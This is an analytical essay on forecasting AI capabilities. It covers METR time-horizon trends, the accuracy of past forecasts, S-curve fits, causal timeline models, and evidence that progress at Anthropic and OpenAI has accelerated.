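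A large enough shock can push a system past a tipping point without any slowing beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, found no such warning before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice, and concluded that random fluctuations had caused them. Studying only famous collapses also makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and found that the ones that collapsed by chance often showed these signs.

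Critical slowing down will probably be of little use in technological forecasting. A random walk has no equilibrium, so r is already 1 and a rise in r cannot serve as a warning. A new invention or a change in policy can alter a growth rate without any earlier loss of stability. The method also needs a lot of data. Detecting a rise in r from 0.5 to 0.7 at two standard errors takes about 126 readings in each of the two periods compared. At one reading every two months, that is 21 years of data before the rise and another 21 after it.

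## How have forecasts of AI capabilities compared with extrapolated trends?

Since 2025, forecasters who extended a recent growth rate have usually come closer to later measurements of AI capability than those who predicted a jump or a ceiling. But growth in early 2026 exceeded the recent rate, and forecasters who adjusted the long-run trend upwards adjusted it too little. Most of this evidence comes from one measure, METR's time horizon, which reflects AI performance on well-specified software tasks much better than on ordinary work.

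### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon is not how long the model works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

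According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

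chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. As tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, it reached 80% success only on tasks of up to 25 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 0.82, which implies that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance at every two-hour task.

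To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 / b, so extending the line is a constant-growth forecast. METR has published successively shorter doubling times:

| Published | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
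| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first figure covers models released since 2019 and the second only those since 2023, so part of the fall comes from using a more recent window. In 2025, METR suggested that the doubling time might already have dropped to between three and five months, but it based this on only six models. METR's January revision also added and removed tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them, and METR (2026) acknowledged that the revision slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

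The estimates are least certain for the best models, because METR has had few tasks long enough to challenge them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least once and four reliably. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at a doubling time of four months.

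In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Before time horizons existed, forecasters mostly predicted benchmark scores, and they often expected too little progress. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Their error was only 13% smaller than if they had predicted no change.

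In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These forecasters had little data to extrapolate from, because the MATH benchmark was only a few months old. A score capped at 100% also cannot keep growing exponentially, which is one reason METR wanted a measure without an upper limit.

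### A jump that did not come

Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw a reasonable causal argument for very fast progress that year. AI companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and computers can check much programming work automatically. Greenblatt thought this might produce a time horizon of eight hours by about August.

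GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, so eight hours was too high by a factor of 3.5. The trend was much closer. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and extending that for eight months at the seven-month doubling time gives about an hour and a half, which is too low by a factor of 1.6. Greenblatt considered eight hours plausible, but it was not his median forecast, so the result is stronger evidence against the argument than against his judgement.

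In his August review he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. He measured a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, and expected about 170 days over the next two years. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

This time he was too cautious. Starting from GPT-5's level, a doubling time of 170 days gives a time horizon of about 5 hours in early February 2026 and under 6 hours in mid-March. The faster 135-day doubling time gives about 6 and 7 hours. METR's estimates for models it tested around those dates were higher, at about 12 hours and at least 16 hours.

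*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, also expected faster progress than the trend. It assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. One commenter on tdo's post read its curve as giving a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was about half an hour. Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a best score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. The actual best score that month was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario was published, so the scenario's error was about as large as that of a no-change forecast.

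### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but raised her median because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

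The baselines below start from Opus 4.5. The constant-increment forecast adds 0.76 hours a month, the average gain between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

| Forecast, in hours | February 2026 | March 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Constant-increment | 6.9 | 8.0 | 15 |
| Constant-growth, doubling every 7 months | 6.4 | 7.4 | 18 |
| Constant-growth, doubling every 4.3 months | 7.5 | 9.5 | 42 |
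| Cotra's median | – | – | 24 |
| METR's estimate | about 12 | at least 16 | – |

The February figure is for Opus 4.6, and the March figure is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both are above every baseline. The February result is weak evidence by itself because the lower end of its range, 5.3 hours, is below all three growing baselines.

By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes a doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate METR published in November. If growth has continued at that rate, the year will end well above her original 80th percentile.

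Cotra's January median was still more accurate than the long-run trend, but extending the recent rate would have been more accurate than either. That rate was already available, since Greenblatt's figure of 135 days is 4.4 months. On a logarithmic scale, her median was about a third of the way from the long-run trend to the recent one. Her colleagues' forecasts were no higher. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% that it would pass 32, which implies a median of about 22 hours.

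Averaging a long and a short window, normally a sensible precaution, cost accuracy here because the faster growth lasted.

### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and first fitted a single S-curve:

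h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. The fitted inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

Their second model has more causal content. It separates a model's base capability, which comes mainly from its initial training on large amounts of text, from its ability to reason step by step before answering:

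h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Both b and r are S-curves, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. This version puts the inflection for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and flexible curves, called splines, in place of the two S-curves. The errors on the data they used for fitting were these:

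| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve's mean squared error is about a twelfth of the exponential's, but the comparison heavily favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential by minimising errors in logarithms. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20% adds about 1,000 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while missing a one-minute horizon by 20% adds only 0.04, so the score depends almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve also has three coefficients, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say their aim was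 to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

Measurements of later models contradict the single S-curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. The best models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, so an inflection at that time implies a ceiling between three and four hours. METR listed Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December, before the paper appeared. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, and the low end of its range is above four hours.

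The two-part model is harder to judge because its path stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattens. The newest model in the data has a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and a seven-month doubling time from there gives less than six hours for that date. METR had already measured at least 16 hours in March, so both paths were too low. The measurements are evidence against a plateau at that level, but they do not support the seven-month trend either.

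The theory behind the two-part model may stay useful longer than the model's fit to the data. Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is the product of several S-curves that take off one after another, it looks exponential for a long time. With four components, growth starts at four times the rate of a single component, falls to three times that rate when the first component levels off, then to two, and ends at zero. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a supply of new components, and neither a trend line nor the theory can show whether that supply is running out. The fitted dates also depended on assuming exactly two components. METR rejects S-curve forecasts because early data barely constrain the ceiling.

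### What causal timeline models add

A causal timeline model forecasts when AI will reach some milestone, often the automation of AI research, from assumptions about computing power, researchers and the work AI contributes. The best known is the AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a simplified version with far fewer parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was late 2032 (METR, 2026).

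These structural models represent a feedback loop that a persistence forecast leaves out. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links: more capable AI models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back, and more effort makes the next AI models more capable.

Even a weak loop matters greatly over long horizons. Suppose the time horizon doubles in four months, and then either research speeds up by 10% with each doubling, or nothing changes, or each doubling takes 10% longer than the last because ideas get harder to find:

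| Assumption | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up by 10% per doubling | 10 times | 240,000 times |
| No change | 8 times | 512 times |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 6.7 times | 106 times |

After a year, the highest path is only about 1.5 times the lowest, a difference too small to detect when the measurement range is 5.3 to 66 hours. After three years, the paths are very far apart. A forecaster can hardly tell from past horizons alone which path applies, so anyone forecasting that far ahead needs some view about causes. Extending the line assumes that the factors speeding progress up and those slowing it down will keep cancelling out.

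A causal model can also estimate what would happen if spending on computing power stopped growing, which the trend line cannot do because that spending grew throughout the years the line covers.

However, the AI Futures Model gets much of its pace from the same trend line. It dates the automation of programming partly by extending METR's time horizons to a required level. In its simplest form, that calculation is

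time needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. That is about four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about two years if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the job requires a horizon of ten working years, that adds another 3.3 doublings, or 12 to 23 months depending on the rate. No one has measured the required horizon, and it affects the timing about as much as the feedback does.

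Such a model and the trend line are therefore not independent evidence when they agree about the next year or two. The simplified model is a more useful check because it works from the growth of computing power and algorithmic progress instead of extending time horizons. Neither model has a long enough record to compare properly with persistence forecasts, since both appeared within the past year or so and their main predictions are about events years away.

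Data on the links would be a better test than the dates. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must believe that at least one link is stronger than they had thought, although the speedup alone does not show which.

### How robust are the horizon and its growth rate?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

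If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every model's time horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the slope of the line on a logarithmic scale stays the same. The slope would change if the factor grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without fixing the shape of the relationship in advance. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore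 much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Each doubling of the horizon takes less improvement on the flat stretch of the scale than on the steeper part, so a model family that improved steadily would cross the flat stretch quickly and then appear to slow down. The best models crossed most of the flat stretch between 2023 and late 2024, so a growth rate estimated from those years alone would have been a poor one to extrapolate. Since then, the horizon has kept growing quickly on the steeper part.

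The time-horizon measure may fail in another way as tasks get longer. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a team could divide them up. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months can likewise be split into pieces of a few weeks. If so, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks, and can also plan and divide the work, might make steady progress on projects of almost any length. Their time horizon would then rise sharply or lose its meaning. She thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

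### Does the trend carry over to real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real workplace. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. His ratios imply that models reached 80% success on tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation for the best models on 1 September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

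Some of that gap comes from the choice of comparison. When Naam matches the estimates to the companies' own models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also calculated his benchmark time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than using METR's measurements. An error in that conversion would look like a failure of the time horizon.

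Naam discusses the objection that tasks no model could complete would also widen the gap. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as stated, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of GPT-5's curve, that alone shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 5.5. An employer would still care about those failures, but they are weak evidence of how long a task the model can handle.

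Even so, the central point about the level seems right, and METR accepts much of it. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and the people it times know less about the project than an employee would, so they take longer. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

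A forecast of growth could still be accurate even if time horizons are much shorter on real work than on the benchmark. If both doubled every four months, horizons on real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months at a ratio of 33 (five doublings) and 28 months at a ratio of 133 (seven doublings). METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different levels, which gives some support to the idea that real work follows the benchmark with a delay.

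Naam also claims, more damagingly, that the growth rate does not carry over either. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is only about one doubling on the benchmark trend, which is too short to establish a different rate, but another year of such data could settle the question. There is reason to take the claim seriously. The research group Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

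METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR researchers found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Two ratings a year apart are not enough to estimate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

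## Has the trend in AI capabilities changed, and how was the change recognised?

The best AI models have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, and analysts took one to two years to establish this. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster in 2024, but they have improved faster since late 2025. Researchers disagree about whether this later acceleration happened because AI itself was contributing to research or because Anthropic was catching up with training methods that OpenAI had used first.

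### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The best models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. It does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. For a single question, the usual formula is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time. Analysts estimate all these values together from the scores of many models. No model has to take every test, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so the index can link models from different years that have no benchmark in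 common.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores about 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150. Steady progress means gaining the same number of points each year. But the size of a point depends on the assumed formula, so an acceleration on the index is more convincing if it also appears on a measure built differently, such as METR's time horizon.

### The acceleration of 2024

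In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. It tested eight curves on each measure in repeated hindcasts, scoring them on how well they predicted the next six months. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

| Measure | First forecasts made from | Strong evidence of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
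| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Yes |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| Index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test | January 2025 | No |

On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise new growth rate.

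The winning method extrapolates, but it also uses causal knowledge about which models had the new kind of training. Nobody could have drawn the second line before a few reasoning models existed, and a forecaster at the time would also have had to guess that the difference in training mattered.

WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on tasks like that, which may be why progress on them did not speed up. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a modest change in the trend. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent confirmations that AI progress in general sped up.

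It is harder to say when the change happened. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration on ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024, five months after the ECI date. Reasoning could still be the cause, because a jump in scores can make a fitted break look too early. Suppose scores rose by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points, and then rose by 15 points a year. A continuous line with one bend would put the bend 3 / (15 − 8) years, or about five months, before the jump.

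METR suggested in March 2025, five months after October 2024, that time horizons might be growing faster. It published a shorter doubling time as its main estimate in January 2026, fifteen months after October 2024, and Epoch AI's hindcasts followed three months later. The idealised calculation gave eight to ten months for detecting a change of this size. METR's shortage of long tasks probably explains some of the difference. Even so, economists took much longer, four years, to recognise the change in American productivity.

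### The acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of ECI, called AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few of the benchmarks link the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores, and the useful part of AECI is its growth rate.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

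| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate on AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval excludes an unchanged growth rate, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis. One reasonable alternative method reduces the estimated acceleration to 10%, which would hardly count as a break. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

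METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If growth is now 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models, was not the reason.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help competitors if published. METR accepted no payment for the work and its staff saw the evidence, so its assessment is more credible than the company's own claims. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot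 judge which one fits best.

People inside the company recognised the change before the public did. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

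Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis. If it had required observation, the company would have had to wait for a lagging measure.

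Some well-informed outsiders were surprised. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### What caused the later break?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has proposed an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. Replying to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist tracks each company's best ECI score separately. In that breakdown, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's growth rate doubled about a year later, and it caught up. Each company's growth rate has doubled once, but the growth rate of the best overall score has not doubled twice. Nobody attributed the first acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not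 good enough, so the second could be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training later.

The argument is hard to dismiss and doesn't depend on hidden evidence. But it has to be about the scale of that training, because Anthropic released a model with an extended reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break date. METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers doesn't settle whether the argument is right. If Anthropic had only caught up with OpenAI and then matched its pace, the overall trend should not have changed. But nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI, as it did before the two breaks, so the overall trend would steepen a little when Anthropic took the lead.

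A change in which company leads can make total growth accelerate even if no company speeds up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this for revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10% and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecaster who sees only the total might look for a cause of faster growth within the companies, though neither has sped up.

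Another explanation for the break is that Anthropic introduced a larger kind of model. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, scored 5.8 points above the AECI trend of Anthropic's earlier best models, which is roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, was only about one point above that trend. If so, the break is largely a level shift, and growth should return to its old rate.

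Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support that reading, but the unreleased models that METR added to the data continued the rise after Mythos, and the estimated acceleration increased from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found a good fit with a compromise that combines a jump at Mythos with later growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The timing is consistent with this compromise, because Mythos could not have helped with the research that produced it and could only speed up work on its successors.

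Todd also considers chance and Anthropic's possible use of more computing power as explanations. METR's finding about training compute counts against the computing power explanation. So does a statement by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

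In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI's contribution could have grown over the autumn or could have prevented a slowdown. The October report is stronger evidence about the pace of progress because it refers to a measured index.

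The explanations make different predictions, although they can all be partly true:

| Explanation | Anthropic's next models | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Growth stays at the new rate or rises further, with more capability from each unit of training compute | Other companies speed up as their researchers get similar help |
| Reasoning training arrived later | Growth stays at the new rate until more of this training stops helping | Little or no break on tasks that the training does not target |
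| A larger kind of model | Growth falls back to the old rate after the jump | Smaller models show no break |

The third is the easiest to test. METR's new trend is about 29 AECI points a year, so the old one was about 15, and the compromise with a jump implies about 25. If growth returns to the old rate, new models will be 14 points below METR's trend within a year. The compromise differs from METR's trend by only 4 points a year, and a single score can be that uncertain. For example, the published range for Gemini 3 Pro on the ordinary ECI is nearly seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4.

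The first two are harder to separate because both allow growth to stay fast. The most useful data would be monthly measurements of the capability Anthropic gets from a fixed amount of training compute, from before and after its researchers began to rely on AI. A company could also have some teams work without its newest models for a few weeks and compare their results with those of other teams, though it would have to accept slowing those teams down.

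### Pretraining loss and capability scores disagree

Another way to tell the explanations apart is to look at models before they receive any reinforcement learning. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its loss is

loss = − average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model always gives the actual token a probability of one quarter, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e^loss, which here is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

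On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss data and proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the data (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the actual token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

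Depending on how METR fits the trend, the loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years before. OpenAI admits that the test data are limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That change came two years before the loss began to fall faster, so it could have distorted the flat part of the curve but is unlikely to have produced the steep part.

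*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known internally as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep fall reflects delayed progress arriving all at once, and gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

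gw's claim can be tested. On METR's two lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years and more before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. Averaged over the four years, that is nearly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. If gw is right, the fall should slow to roughly that average once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Loss would then fall by about 0.02 over the next six months, compared with 0.08 if the recent trend continues.

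Anthropic's data give gw some support. According to METR's reading, reported in Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR notes that this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was almost flat. The companies use different test data, so their losses cannot be compared directly. Still, if Anthropic's loss did start falling faster, late reasoning training cannot explain everything that has changed there, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

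Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026, even though another measure changed sevenfold. Kinniment and colleagues describe the MCI in their November update. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use extra output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Improvement in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two sources of progress has changed over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models write as much as they need. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than reports.

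The hypothesis is plausible because large capability gains have come with almost no change in loss before. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but left the loss almost unchanged. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap is larger than the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which took the industry fourteen months.

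An index can therefore rise at a steady rate while the contributions of its causes change. If pretraining adds 2 points a year and reinforcement learning adds 14, and each later adds 8, the index rises by 16 points a year throughout. Anyone extending the trend would be right in both periods, but would not know that the forecast had come to depend more on pretraining, which might stop producing gains at a different time from reinforcement learning.

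The indices may also be too imprecise to show a small break yet. If growth rose from 16 to 20 points a year in February, the best model in November would be only 3 points higher than expected, well within the uncertainty for a single model.

### Can an acceleration be extrapolated?

A forecaster who accepts that progress has doubled in pace must decide what to carry forward. The new pace may continue, or the pace itself may keep rising. Let the old rate be one year of progress per year. The totals are then:

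| Assumption | Progress after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pace returns to the old rate | 1 year's worth | 3 |
| Pace stays at twice the old rate | 2 | 6 |
| Pace continues to double every year | 2.9 | 20 |

The bottom row is still a persistence forecast, but it assumes that the acceleration will continue. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. The forecast is very sensitive to its starting point. With METR's estimate for all developers, a pace of 1.4 that rises 1.4-fold a year, the three-year total is about 7 instead of 20. The forecast also relies on a single observed change in pace. In DNA sequencing, a forecaster who extended the fastest year of cost declines would have been wrong by a factor of about 30 four years later.

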